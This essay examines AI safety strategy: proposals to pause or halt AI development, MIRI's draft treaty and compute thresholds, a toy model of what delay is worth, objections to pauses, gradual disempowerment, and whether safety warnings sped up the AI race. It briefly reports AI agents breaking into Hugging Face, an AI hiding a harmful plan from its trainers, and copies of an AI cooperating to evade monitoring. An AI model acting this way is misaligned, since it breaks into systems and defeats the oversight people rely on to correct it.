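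One reader objected that only about 300 people worked on alignment, while perhaps 30,000 worked on making AI more capable. If one person can cancel out one developer's work, a year of effort delays AI by 1/30,000 of a year, or about 18 minutes. To delay it by 15 hours, a person would have to be about 50 times better at slowing AI than the average developer is at speeding it up. Someone who designs a safety test that leads a large company to hold back a model might manage that, but someone who gives a few talks probably wouldn't.

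Larsen and his co-authors especially valued "end time", a delay just before somebody builds a dangerous system. By then there would be more alignment researchers, who would know what kind of AI they had to align and could use advanced AI systems as assistants. They thought a year of research with such assistants might be worth 5 to 10 years in 2022. Their favourite example was a developer running a test shortly before releasing an AI, finding that it misbehaves, and then stopping and warning other developers.

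Governments had almost no role in this plan. The three wanted to hold conferences with AI companies, develop tests for dangerous behaviour, and write papers that turned abstract worries into experiments. They said they had less experience with governance than with technical research.

They also accepted that slowing the most careful companies could let a careless one catch up, although they guessed that the leaders were more than six months ahead. They would take that risk because they thought most of the danger came from nobody having a solution to alignment, and much less from the wrong company building the AI first. Larsen still considered that risk the strongest argument against their proposal. Someone who expects researchers to solve alignment soon should worry more about who builds the AI and less about the time left.

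More recent versions of the plan give governments a larger role. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo's team, whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In *Plan A*, the United States and China agree to ban runaway AI self-improvement and can verify each other's compliance. Researchers solve alignment during a cautious decade before superintelligence arrives in 2040. The team presents this as what should happen, so it is not evidence that the two countries would agree.

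In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He wrote that in four years AI models had gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. If he is right about the difference in speed, legislators need extra time as much as researchers do.

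### Decades

MIRI wants a much longer halt. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement to postpone superintelligence for "potentially decades". They suggested possible conditions for lifting the halt. Alignment researchers would need a years-long record of solving the problems they set themselves, and experts would have to agree that the methods worked. Governments would need strong controls on misuse, and any project to build superintelligence would have to proceed cautiously under international monitoring.

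The agreement would control AI mainly through computing power. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. These limits are low compared with existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, beginning with GPT-4. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

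Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. Running continuously, they would take a week to reach the threshold for monitoring and two years to reach the threshold for a ban, so cheating with a legal number of chips would be slow. Hibbard suggested in 2003 that regulation should begin at about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is roughly the speed of a single H100.

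Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on computing. Scher and his colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold every year. After two years, a training run just under the limit would match one that needs 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations today. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the team thought might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable.

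So the agreement would also restrict research on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways of spreading training across many places. The team admitted restricting research is normally a bad idea. They thought only thousands or tens of thousands of people had the skills for this work, so governments could check on them through interviews, intelligence agencies and whistleblower protections. The plan depends on this part, which is also the most intrusive.

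MIRI's ideas about who should run an international agreement changed quickly. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposed an international agency whose council would have 15 members with one vote each. In the November 2025 version, the United States and China would run the agreement by unanimous consent, and each would rely partly on its own spies to check on the other. Those two countries may find this easier to accept, but it gives other countries less say. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could use targeted cyberattacks or military force against a project to build superintelligence.

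Scher and colleagues thought a shorter or narrower halt might fail. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A worldwide halt of five years might reduce the danger substantially, but alignment could take longer, and governments could always end a long halt early. They also rejected waiting for clearer evidence, because once a dangerous model existed, governments would have to control who ran it as well as who trained new ones. They conceded that there was no political will for the agreement in 2025.

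Yudkowsky and Soares hope to use the time to make people more intelligent. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, an online supplement to their book, they compare today's alignment researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they were close to turning lead into gold. They think people a step or two smarter than Einstein might learn to tell a real solution from a mistake that looks appealing. Unlike an AI, such people would also start with ordinary human motives.

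Yudkowsky and Soares are unsure whether human enhancement would work, but call it the most promising of several options that humanity should explore. It would need many enhanced researchers and perhaps decades of work, which is too slow for an AI race that might end in six years. They would also accept help from people who dislike the idea, since everyone could agree to stop AI first and argue about enhancement later. The plan replaces one unsolved technical problem with another, but biologists could work on the new one without risking extinction each time an experiment failed.

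MIRI still wants a technical solution in the end. Its summary describes the agreement as "breathing room" for research into how to design superhuman minds safely. Larsen and colleagues also wanted time for research, but they expected to need far less time and to rely on people much like themselves.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban with no fixed length. The ban would stay in place until most scientists agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". People can sign the statement whether they expect scientists to agree in five years or never. But solving alignment would not be enough to end the ban, because the public would also have to want superintelligence.

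Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Prince Harry, his wife Meghan, Steve Bannon and Geoffrey Hinton among the signatories of a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety later counted more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the organisers' own polling found that 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. Unlike the one-sentence statement of 2023, the 2025 statement proposed a remedy, but it did not cover inspectors, chips or which countries had to join. An essay in Persuasion went further and called an international prohibition "the only solution", arguing that no technical solution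 was in sight.

### How much is a delay worth?

A simple model shows why people who agree that more time would help can still want very different policies. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that dangerous AI arrives in five years, and that the time researchers need to solve alignment follows an exponential distribution with an average of *m* years. That means they have the same chance of finding the solution in any year, however long they have already been looking. The chance that they are ready after *t* years is

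1 − *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>.

If *m* is 20, the chance of being ready after five years is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.25</sup>, or about 22%. A two-year delay changes *t* from 5 to 7 and raises the chance to 30%.

| Average time alignment needs | No delay | Two years' delay | Ten years' delay | Delay needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% | 75% | 95% | None |
| 20 years | 22% | 30% | 53% | 9 years |
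| 200 years | 2.5% | 3.4% | 7.2% | 134 years |

Somebody who thinks alignment needs about 20 years can see a halt as a way to buy time. Ten more years would more than double the chance of success, and the halt could end once the research was done. If they thought alignment needed about 200 years, they would put the chance that nobody is ready when a ten-year halt ends at 93%. They would then want the halt to continue until something made the problem easier, so for practical purposes the halt would be the solution.

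The model also shows what Yudkowsky and Soares hope to gain from enhancement. If ordinary researchers would take 200 years on average to solve alignment, they have an 18% chance of solving it within 40 years. If researchers who work ten times as fast take over after 20 years, the chance rises to 67%.

A two-year pause is worth most to people with moderate views of how hard alignment is, while confident optimists and extreme pessimists both have some reason to be unimpressed by it. Two extra years raise the chance of solving alignment in time by 12 percentage points if it needs about five years, but by only one point if it needs 200. The gain is also less than one point if alignment needs a single year, because researchers would almost certainly be ready anyway.

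Most people are unsure which row of the table applies, and their best estimate can change while they wait. Suppose a government thinks the average time needed to solve alignment is equally likely to be 20 years or 200. It should expect a 12% chance of success without a delay and a 30% chance with a ten-year delay. But if fifteen years pass without a solution, it should think the 200-year figure about twice as likely as the 20-year one. A halt meant to be temporary could become permanent in this way.

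The assumption that researchers have the same chance every year probably exaggerates this effect. They may make progress toward a solution, and a government that saw signs of that progress would have reason to keep waiting. The model also assumes that research continues at full speed during a pause, that nobody breaks the rules and that AI does not advance suddenly when the pause ends.

### Could a pause backfire?

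Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, challenged those assumptions when she opposed a pause in an online debate among effective altruists in September 2023. She argued that engineers rarely get a complicated system right on the first attempt, so they have to test it, find the faults and try again. A pause would confine alignment researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align fairly well. In the model, if research runs at half speed during a ten-year delay, the chance of being ready falls from 53% to 39%, because the delay counts for only five years. If research stops completely, the chance stays at 22%.

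Belrose's evidence was the period before GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study and relied mostly on theory. She noted that MIRI admitted its efforts in those years had failed. But very few people worked on alignment then, so a shortage of researchers may explain as much of the failure as a shortage of models. Researchers would also have much more to study during a pause that began now. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents supports Belrose's claim that stronger models reveal problems that don't show up in weaker ones, but it is hard to reconcile with her confidence that alignment was going well.

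That confidence came from what she called the white box argument. A parent cannot see or adjust the connections in a child's brain, but engineers can read and change every number in a neural network. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, she argued, training would almost certainly weaken the plan, because the plan would not help the AI please its human judges and training favours simple solutions. Yudkowsky worried that an AI could please its judges by hiding the plan. Training would then put no direct pressure on the AI to drop it, and engineers who can read every number still can't tell what the numbers mean.

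Belrose's objection applies especially to MIRI's agreement, which caps training well below the scale of existing models. It also bans further training of existing models that uses more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, although its inspectors could authorise runs for narrow safety purposes. One reader complained that the agreement would slow practical safety research considerably and had no good plan for ending the halt. The slower research troubles MIRI's leaders less because they do not expect such research to succeed in time.

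Belrose also doubted that every important country would join a halt. Those that stayed out would welcome investment and the least cautious researchers, and illegal laboratories in countries that had paused could rent computers abroad. Suppose there is a 5% chance in each year of a ten-year halt that someone builds a dangerous AI with no concern for safety. The chance that nobody does so in ten years is about 60%, so if alignment needs 20 years on average, the chance of a good outcome falls from 53% to 32%. That is still better than the 22% without a halt, but if the yearly risk is above about 8%, the halt makes a good outcome less likely.

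This is a strong argument for including as many countries as possible, which is what MIRI proposes. But Belrose also objected to a worldwide pause, because she thought any authority strong enough to enforce one could become a permanent global tyranny. Scher and colleagues accepted that governments might abuse the power to monitor chips and track researchers, but they thought the present course was more dangerous, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, between one and ten people might control it. Nobody can measure either risk well. Inspecting a few large buildings seems unlikely to produce a tyranny by itself, but supervising what scientists may study, for decades, gives a government more power to abuse.

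Her remaining worry was a sudden jump at the end of a pause. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum could buy doubled about every two and a half years. At that rate it would grow by a factor of 16 during a ten-year pause and 256 during a twenty-year one, and developers could use all of it as soon as the pause ended. If AI then improved very quickly, researchers would have less time to find and correct mistakes. The jump would be much smaller after a short pause. Over the six months that the 2023 open letter asked for, the computing power a given sum could buy would grow by about 15%. MIRI's agreement would restrict research on better chips, so the stock of unused computing power should grow more slowly, but a pause on AI training alone would not have this protection.

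Belrose thought that advocates of a pause had to prove their case, since governments do not pause most new technologies. One reader replied that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the question was whether other countries would join a pause. Belrose and MIRI agree that a pause in only a few Western countries would not work.

### Solving alignment may not be enough

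In the model, the world is safe once researchers have solved alignment. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their future even if every AI did what its owner wanted. Companies, governments and individuals would keep choosing AI over people because it did the work better, until people had little influence left.

They began by asking why economies and states serve people as well as they do. Voting and shopping are part of the answer, but they thought the more important reason was that these systems cannot function without people. In the United States, for example, wages have made up about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. Even a cruel government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army.

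Suppose a government raises 100 units of revenue, 80 of which depend on people's work. A general strike could cost it up to 80 units, so it has to listen to the strikers. If AI later does most of the work and taxes on AI companies provide 95 of the 100 units, the same strike could cost at most 5, and the government can ignore it. People still have the right to vote and strike, but both now depend on the government's goodwill.

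Using one institution to correct another may just move the problem. If the government taxed AI companies and gave the money to citizens, Kulveit and colleagues pointed out, citizens would depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them. Similarly, a government that protected its citizens from harmful AI-made culture would gain more power over what they read and watched.

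Kulveit and colleagues suggested measuring how many important decisions AI makes, requiring human oversight for some of them, and restricting what AI systems may own. They expected such limits to be mostly "stopgaps", because every limit means forgoing some profit, which gives somebody a reason to evade it. Countries that accepted the limits might also fall behind those that did not. They stressed that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that aligning individual systems was not enough.

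Kulveit and colleagues make a weaker case that people would let this happen. An AI that served its owner might warn them that they were losing influence and help them do something about it. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggested that AI delegates could represent people's interests. Delegates would protect people who own capable AI systems better than people who don't, so ownership would matter a great deal, and engineers can't settle who owns the systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If so, a government that could interrupt progress could change the outcome.

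If this argument is right, governance will always be needed. Yudkowsky's original Friendly AI was supposed to handle power and fairness itself, so that engineers could replace institutions. If people instead build AIs that obey their owners, they will need rules about ownership, taxation and political power long after alignment is solved. Scher and colleagues also wanted time for governments to deal with unemployment, misuse and concentrated power, and thought this would take years even if alignment proved easy.

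### The companies' employees ask for help

In July 2026, people inside the AI companies asked the American government for the means to slow down. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for an international effort to develop technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It said the leading companies believed they might be close to automating AI research. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years.

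The letter called for the tools to slow down if that ever became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown (Fortune, 2026). This resembles the "off switch" that MIRI proposed in 2024 as a fallback, and it makes the letter easy to sign for people who disagree about almost everything else. The signatures were unevenly spread across companies. In a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI, compared with 191 at Google and 62 at Meta.

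Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the letter's signatories accepted that no company could risk slowing down alone. In Grace's simple arms race, a player facing a moderate risk of disaster should hold back only if its rival does, and the letter asked governments to make it possible for companies to hold back together. The companies' brief pauses later that year did not settle whether one of them could stop alone for long.

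The day after the letter appeared, Altman told reporters on Capitol Hill that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording. But talks do not give a government the means to slow anyone down, and neither do the new state and European laws on catastrophic risk, because a company can have the framework they require and still develop AI as fast as it likes.

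MIRI's summary suggests how the United States and China could go further in stages. First they would promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and each would track the chips within its own borders. Next they would set up secure channels between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. Someone who wants a two-year pause and someone who wants a forty-year halt could both support all of these steps.

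They would disagree again when the time came to lift the limits. Under MIRI's agreement, either the United States or China could block a fundamental change to the rules, and either could leave with twelve months' notice.

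## Was the delay a mistake?

An agreement between the United States and China would need inspectors, chip registers and people who know how to negotiate over both, and hardly any of this existed for AI in 2025. The AI safety community could have started this work twenty years earlier. Whether the delay was a mistake depends on how good the community's reasons were for leaving governments alone, and on whether anybody would have used the work.

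### Is "technical solutionism" a fair name?

Critics sometimes call the old outlook technical solutionism, meaning that its supporters treated a social or political problem as one that engineers could solve alone. Architects and planners used the word "solutionism" first, and the writer Evgeny Morozov later used it to criticize Silicon Valley in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In an extract published by the Canadian magazine Policy Options, he applied it to people who recast complicated social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions".

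Morozov objected to more than the use of gadgets where laws would work better. He thought solutionists often misunderstood the problem from the start and sometimes got rid of useful things, such as ambiguity in politics. One of his examples was an online-course start-up that had students grade one another's essays and gave each essay the average of five grades. This is far cheaper than having a professor read the essay, so he expected cost-conscious universities to choose it even though it taught students less about how to think. A technical fix can therefore do harm by drawing support away from a harder reform.

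Powell (2013), in *Book review*, thought that Morozov had not developed his critique of solutionism much beyond the superficial. Six years later, Andrew Selbst and four co-authors gave it a narrower form. They described five traps for designers of software that is supposed to be fair, such as programs that help judges decide whom to release before trial. One of these, the solutionism trap, is failing to consider that the best answer may involve no technology. Selbst and his co-authors thought the risk was greatest where people disagree politically about what the goal means, or where the situation is too complicated to model. They also warned that somebody who starts from the technology never asks whether to build it.

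Others made similar complaints about AI safety. In 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, argued in the journal *Science* that technical methods alone would not make AI safe. They did not think technologists alone should decide which risks count or whose values an AI should follow. The following year, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the field's culture through its web forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that the community's recruiting and its production of knowledge reinforce each other. That helps explain how a belief could spread without much checking by outsiders, though the belief could still be true.

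The early outlook combined three beliefs, and the charge of solutionism does not apply equally to all of them. Saying that a superintelligence needs good goals is no more solutionist than saying that a bridge needs sound steel. People who want strict laws can also hold this belief, as MIRI does.

The charge is much stronger against the belief that a Friendly AI would be enough. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to keep the peace, share out the solar system and work out what counts as fair, which are among the things people disagree about most. Coherent extrapolated volition was partly an attempt to avoid this problem, since humanity could have replaced the whole procedure. But it does not answer Lazar and Nelson's objection, because a few programmers would still have made the first choice for everyone.

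People who believed regulation would fail may have been wrong, but their belief was a claim about politics, so it is odd to accuse them of ignoring politics. Yudkowsky considered giving up the technology altogether, as Selbst and his co-authors would want, and gave his reasons for rejecting the idea. Goertzel and Pitt asked how an inspector would recognise forbidden software, and Shulman worked through the comparison with nuclear weapons.

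Morozov admitted that many of his own criticisms fitted three patterns that the social theorist Albert Hirschman had found in conservative objections to reform: that a reform will make the problem worse, that it will have no effect, or that it will endanger something valuable. Yudkowsky's 2001 case against a ban also used all three. He argued that a failed ban would hand AI to less careful builders, that a lone hacker would get round it, and that it would cripple academic discussion of friendliness. Such arguments are sometimes right, but opponents of universal suffrage and the welfare state used them too, which is a reason to check them against cases.

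The community did little to check whether regulation would fail, and MIRI's 2013 article on how policymakers would cope was only a small step toward finding out. The people who expected regulation to fail had made a considered judgment, but they were more confident than their evidence justified. "Solutionism" is a fair name for the hope that a good enough machine would make politics unnecessary, but it doesn't describe this overconfidence well.

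### A blind spot for power

Andrew Critch made a related criticism from inside the community in 2021. His post *Power dynamics as a blind spot or blurry spot* reported that ordinary AI researchers with a conscience were much easier to interest than LessWrong readers in the question of how a large number of people with many AIs would get along. Some of those readers told him this showed the subject was unimportant, since they reasoned more carefully. He thought they had learned to avoid thinking about it.

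Some of the delay was deliberate. For a time, influential members of the community avoided discussing whose values a powerful AI would represent, because they feared that companies and governments would fight over the answer. Critch quoted Yudkowsky, who remembered that people working on alignment had a vague sense of common purpose before Elon Musk became involved. Yudkowsky said he had to defend this shared purpose "every time some wise fool sniffed and said 'Friendly to who?'", and he held Musk partly responsible for destroying it.

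Critch himself was reluctant for a different reason. As a graduate student between about 2010 and 2013, he would tell people that AI might wipe out humanity, and they would ask who gets to decide how safe it should be. He felt they were changing the subject and came to resist the question. By 2015 he thought conflict between the people who build and use AI could itself contribute to extinction, and when he told others who worried about extinction, they resisted the idea in the same way.

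He also blamed the way the community had read Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, which warned that people "go funny in the head when talking about politics". The essay did not tell anyone to stay out of politics, but Critch suspected that readers who doubted their own judgment had taken it that way and so never got any practice. He counted 32 well-regarded LessWrong posts that cited it. At least five people he respected had told him they found it hard to think about subjects on which their friends or co-workers disagreed with them.

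MIRI's technical agenda may have added to the problem. It dealt with one AI serving one person or group, which is a sensible place for a mathematician to start. In 2015, well-known researchers such as Andrew Ng were comparing fear of powerful AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Critch speculated that MIRI's friends defended this simple case against such dismissals for so long that they stopped noticing what it left out.

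Paul Christiano replied that Critch was mixing up two activities. One is thinking about how conflict makes everybody worse off and what could prevent it, and the other is trying to change who has power. Christiano believed the community did a great deal of the first. He guessed that 10 to 20% of its work concerned situations with several AIs, compared with less than 2% of the papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2020. The community did little of the second. Christiano himself had deliberately done little of it because he preferred to work on things that benefit every side.

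Critch answered that average AI researchers were the wrong comparison. He said the future would depend on people highly skilled at shifting the balance of power, and he thought the community mostly looked down on those skills. He suspected people who were afraid of manipulation had first avoided political action and then stopped thinking about power at all.

Christiano's percentages were rough guesses, and Critch relied on his own experience, so neither settles how common the avoidance was. Yudkowsky's remark is better evidence because he was describing his own conduct. It also suggests a different fault from solutionism. Solutionists fail to see that a problem is political, but Yudkowsky saw this and so tried to keep people from talking about it. His silence might have been worthwhile if it had prevented a contest for control, but Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to Google in 2015, and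 by then few people in the community had any practice in the subject.

### Habits that outlasted the plan

Wei Dai thinks some of Yudkowsky's early attitudes still do harm. The list Dai drew up in late 2025 included the urge to race to build a Friendly AI and two beliefs about philosophy. The first is that people already understand what morality fundamentally is, so the most urgent open question is decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. The second is that academic philosophers are bad at their jobs, and alignment researchers can solve the necessary problems themselves while they build the AI. Dai had argued against both, but he wrote that perhaps he had not argued hard enough, because decision theory was his own subject and he had enjoyed the recognition.

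There is some evidence that decision theory owes its place to one man, Yudkowsky. He once withheld his theory to test other people's ability, dropping hints and asking the institute's staff to work it out. By Dai's account, none of them came close until Dai published his own version. Dai also saw little interest in the subject at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, where Yudkowsky has less influence. Another researcher thought people would have reached similar ideas anyway once they considered minds that can be copied. He said safety staff at the companies do discuss decision theory in private, for example when they ask whether copies of an AI might cooperate to evade monitoring. Dai said this changed his view a little.

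His complaint about amateur philosophy drew a sharper response. The alignment researcher who had defended racing to build a Friendly AI blamed academic philosophy's slow progress on its tools, and thought that theoretical computer science finally made its problems tractable. Another participant objected that formalizing ethics this way would remove everything that makes people care about it and leave an uninteresting formal exercise. Morozov had similarly complained that by the time solutionists solve a problem, it has become a different one. A third participant agreed with Dai that researchers underestimate the difficulty, but thought it would be easier to teach philosophy to alignment researchers than to persuade professors to change what they work on.

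Dai took the shortage of good philosophers as a sign that civilisation was not ready for advanced AI, and he wanted others to see it as a reason to wait. People who believe the philosophical problems are manageable have less reason to ask for a delay, so that belief may have held back support for governance as much as any argument about enforcement did.

Some people also still favour racing to build the right AI first. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, divided the AI safety community into those who want to "race to superintelligence safely" and those who don't want to race. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* summarised him as saying that people in the racing camp typically argue that superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country had better build it first. The post called the division counterproductive, and some people,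 such as Dai's opponent, would fit neither camp.

None of this proves that today's racers inherited their reasoning from Yudkowsky. Vinge reasoned in much the same way before him, and a company that wants to build something profitable can work out that somebody else will build it if the company doesn't. Yudkowsky now argues against racing, and his former opponents at the companies have not followed him, which suggests that incentives matter more than his example.

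### Would an earlier start have helped?

The case for starting earlier rests on how long it takes to train people and build institutions. CSET opened in 2019 and soon published detailed studies of the chip supply chain. By October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, several former CSET staff were working in the Biden administration. CSET gained influence quickly, but few new institutes have its money or a founder with his experience of government. This kind of work also carries a danger. The restrictions made chips a subject of government control, as Hibbard had wanted in 2003, but as part of a contest with China.

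Much smaller sums could probably have paid for a small group of specialists several years before the community had one. At MIRI's 2015 rate of spending, a fifth of its budget would have come to $2 million over ten years, a little more than the $1.5 million that started Bostrom's policy centre.

One participant in the 2025 discussion guessed that if MIRI had worked more on governance, public statements about superintelligence might have come a year or two earlier. They said such statements began only when Dan Hendrycks became involved. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, which published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. But the timing of that statement also depended partly on events. Geoffrey Hinton left Google that spring because recent systems had alarmed him, so a similar statement in 2021 would probably have lacked his signature, the most famous on the 2023 statement.

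Policymakers were already listening to concerns about AI before ChatGPT, although the usual defense of the delay, that they wouldn't have listened, is mostly true for extinction. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT. Officials were listening to people who worried about hiring software, credit scores and police surveillance, because those people had prepared arguments about products that already existed.

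The Act is also the best evidence for another objection, that early laws aim at the wrong target. The Commission's draft sorted AI systems by what people use them for, such as choosing job applicants. A general-purpose model like GPT-3 has no single use, so the draft had no rules for its developer. Governments began to discuss the gap late in 2021, and the Future of Life Institute was among the groups that asked them to close it. The final law of 2024 placed duties on developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

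The first draft of the EU AI Act missed the systems that worried the AI safety community, but having a draft saved time. The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, 52 months after the Commission's proposal. If the Commission had started work when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and taken equally long, they would have taken effect in July 2027, nearly two years later. That probably overstates the time saved, because legislators spent part of the 52 months arguing about these models, and they can work faster when alarmed. An early failure can also help by showing later drafters what caused trouble. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risk in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later, after its drafters had seen which parts of the first bill caused trouble.

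Nanotechnology is a less encouraging comparison. The Foresight Institute drafted its safety guidelines in 1999, mainly to stop self-replicating machines from spreading out of control. Nobody has built such machines. By 2004 Drexler, whose work had inspired the guidelines, and a colleague were arguing that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. Had governments turned the guidelines into law, inspectors would have spent their time on a device that did not exist, while ordinary nanoparticles raised more immediate health questions. The guidelines did little damage because they were voluntary, and draft AI laws would also do little damage if they were not enacted.

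A law on superintelligence written in 2005 would probably have had similar faults, except where it relied on measuring something physical, as Hibbard's limit on computing power did. This suggests that early work on monitoring chips would have been more useful than early work on what a safe AI must look like.

The 1975 Asilomar conference is the most often cited example of scientists restraining themselves. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people met at Asilomar the following February and agreed on precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed them within a few years as the experiments proved safer than people had feared.

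The biologists acted quickly, within about three years of the first experiments, when they could say which ones worried them. They also had the NIH, which paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money from a laboratory that ignored its rules, though those rules did not bind private companies. The comparison therefore supports preparing an authority in advance more than it supports writing detailed rules. AI has had no equivalent of the NIH, since the companies that train the largest models pay for them with private money. Nobody could withhold funds from a company that disregarded the principles FLI drew up at Asilomar in 2017.

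Judging by these cases, the delay before 2012 seems to have done less harm than critics suggest. Deep learning had not yet shown what kind of AI was coming, and hardly anybody could have named the companies to regulate. The delay from 2015 to 2022 is harder to excuse, because by then there were rich funders, policy institutes and a few identifiable companies, and the cost of training was rising steeply.

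Yudkowsky said in an interview that he did his "crying in 2015". A commenter took this to mean that he lost hope when OpenAI appeared, but he cannot have lost it completely, because MIRI began an ambitious new technical project two years later. If he did lose most of his hope in 2015, MIRI waited more than eight years after that to make policy its priority. Another participant defended MIRI's earlier choice, arguing that a plan which began with theory at least failed gracefully, because it stopped before MIRI had built anything dangerous. That is an advantage over starting a company, but a policy programme could have failed just as gracefully and would have left behind some trained people.

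### Did the warnings speed up the race?

People feared that government attention would start a race, but the race began without it. Some critics now say the community started the race by telling ambitious engineers how important AI would be. According to an account Dai cited, Shane Legg first heard about AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn, a longtime funder of AI safety, helped finance Anthropic.

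Dai cited this history as an argument against MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. One respondent replied that Yudkowsky had made separate decisions to plan such an AI and to tell the world how much AI mattered. MIRI could have worked on its plan without giving talks or introducing anybody to investors, and Yudkowsky could have given the talks without planning to build anything. The respondent doubted that the plan itself had accelerated anyone. DeepMind pursued quite different research, and its founders probably expected MIRI to fail, so they were not hurrying to beat it.

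The distinction is sound, so someone can condemn the plan without condemning the publicity. Dai himself had wanted more publicity about the dangers. The talk Legg heard is also a poor example of a warning, because in 2000 Yudkowsky was still trying to speed up the Singularity.

The publicity probably brought powerful AI somewhat closer, but it also recruited nearly everyone who worked on alignment. The respondent was unsure how to weigh these effects, but thought that people whose lives are in danger should normally hear about it. As a rough calculation, suppose that without publicity alignment would take 40 years on average, with the same chance of a solution every year, and dangerous AI would arrive in six. Researchers would then have a 14% chance of being ready. If publicity brings the AI forward by a year but doubles the speed of alignment research, the chance rises to 22%. Under these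 assumptions, doubling the speed of research is worth it as long as publicity cuts the time left by less than half.

Nobody knows how much publicity shortened the time. The results that convinced large companies to invest in deep learning came in 2012 from Hinton's group at Toronto, which had no connection with the Singularity Institute. The race would presumably have started in some form without Yudkowsky, though it might have started later, or with founders who had never heard that AI could be dangerous. Tallinn has made a similar point about his investments, saying that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money. He describes his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". Dai, by contrast, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

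A harsher critic pointed out that the community had set out to advance alignment faster than AI capabilities, and had helped to do the reverse. One reply was that this did not necessarily reveal a mistake, because making AI more capable was much easier than aligning it, and some of the people who learned about AGI were bound to race towards it. The critic thought this reasoning was itself the problem, because people who consider an outcome inevitable stop worrying about contributing to it, and may end up among those who do most to bring it about.

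The founding of OpenAI is the critic's main example. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. A sceptic read the email as coming from an ambitious man who had seen an opportunity. Musk's colleagues and rivals did raise the dangers. According to documents from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind used an essay by Scott Alexander to challenge Musk over the plan to make AGI open. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in 2016 that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI.

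Altman's reasoning matches Yudkowsky's 2001 case against regulation, whether or not Altman got it from him. People in the industry heard from the AI safety community that superintelligence was coming, that it might kill everyone, and that governments could not prevent it. Anyone who believed this and trusted themselves had a reason to start a company. If the community had spent those years arguing that governments could prevent it, Altman might still have founded OpenAI, but he would have had to explain to Musk why he was not asking for a law instead.
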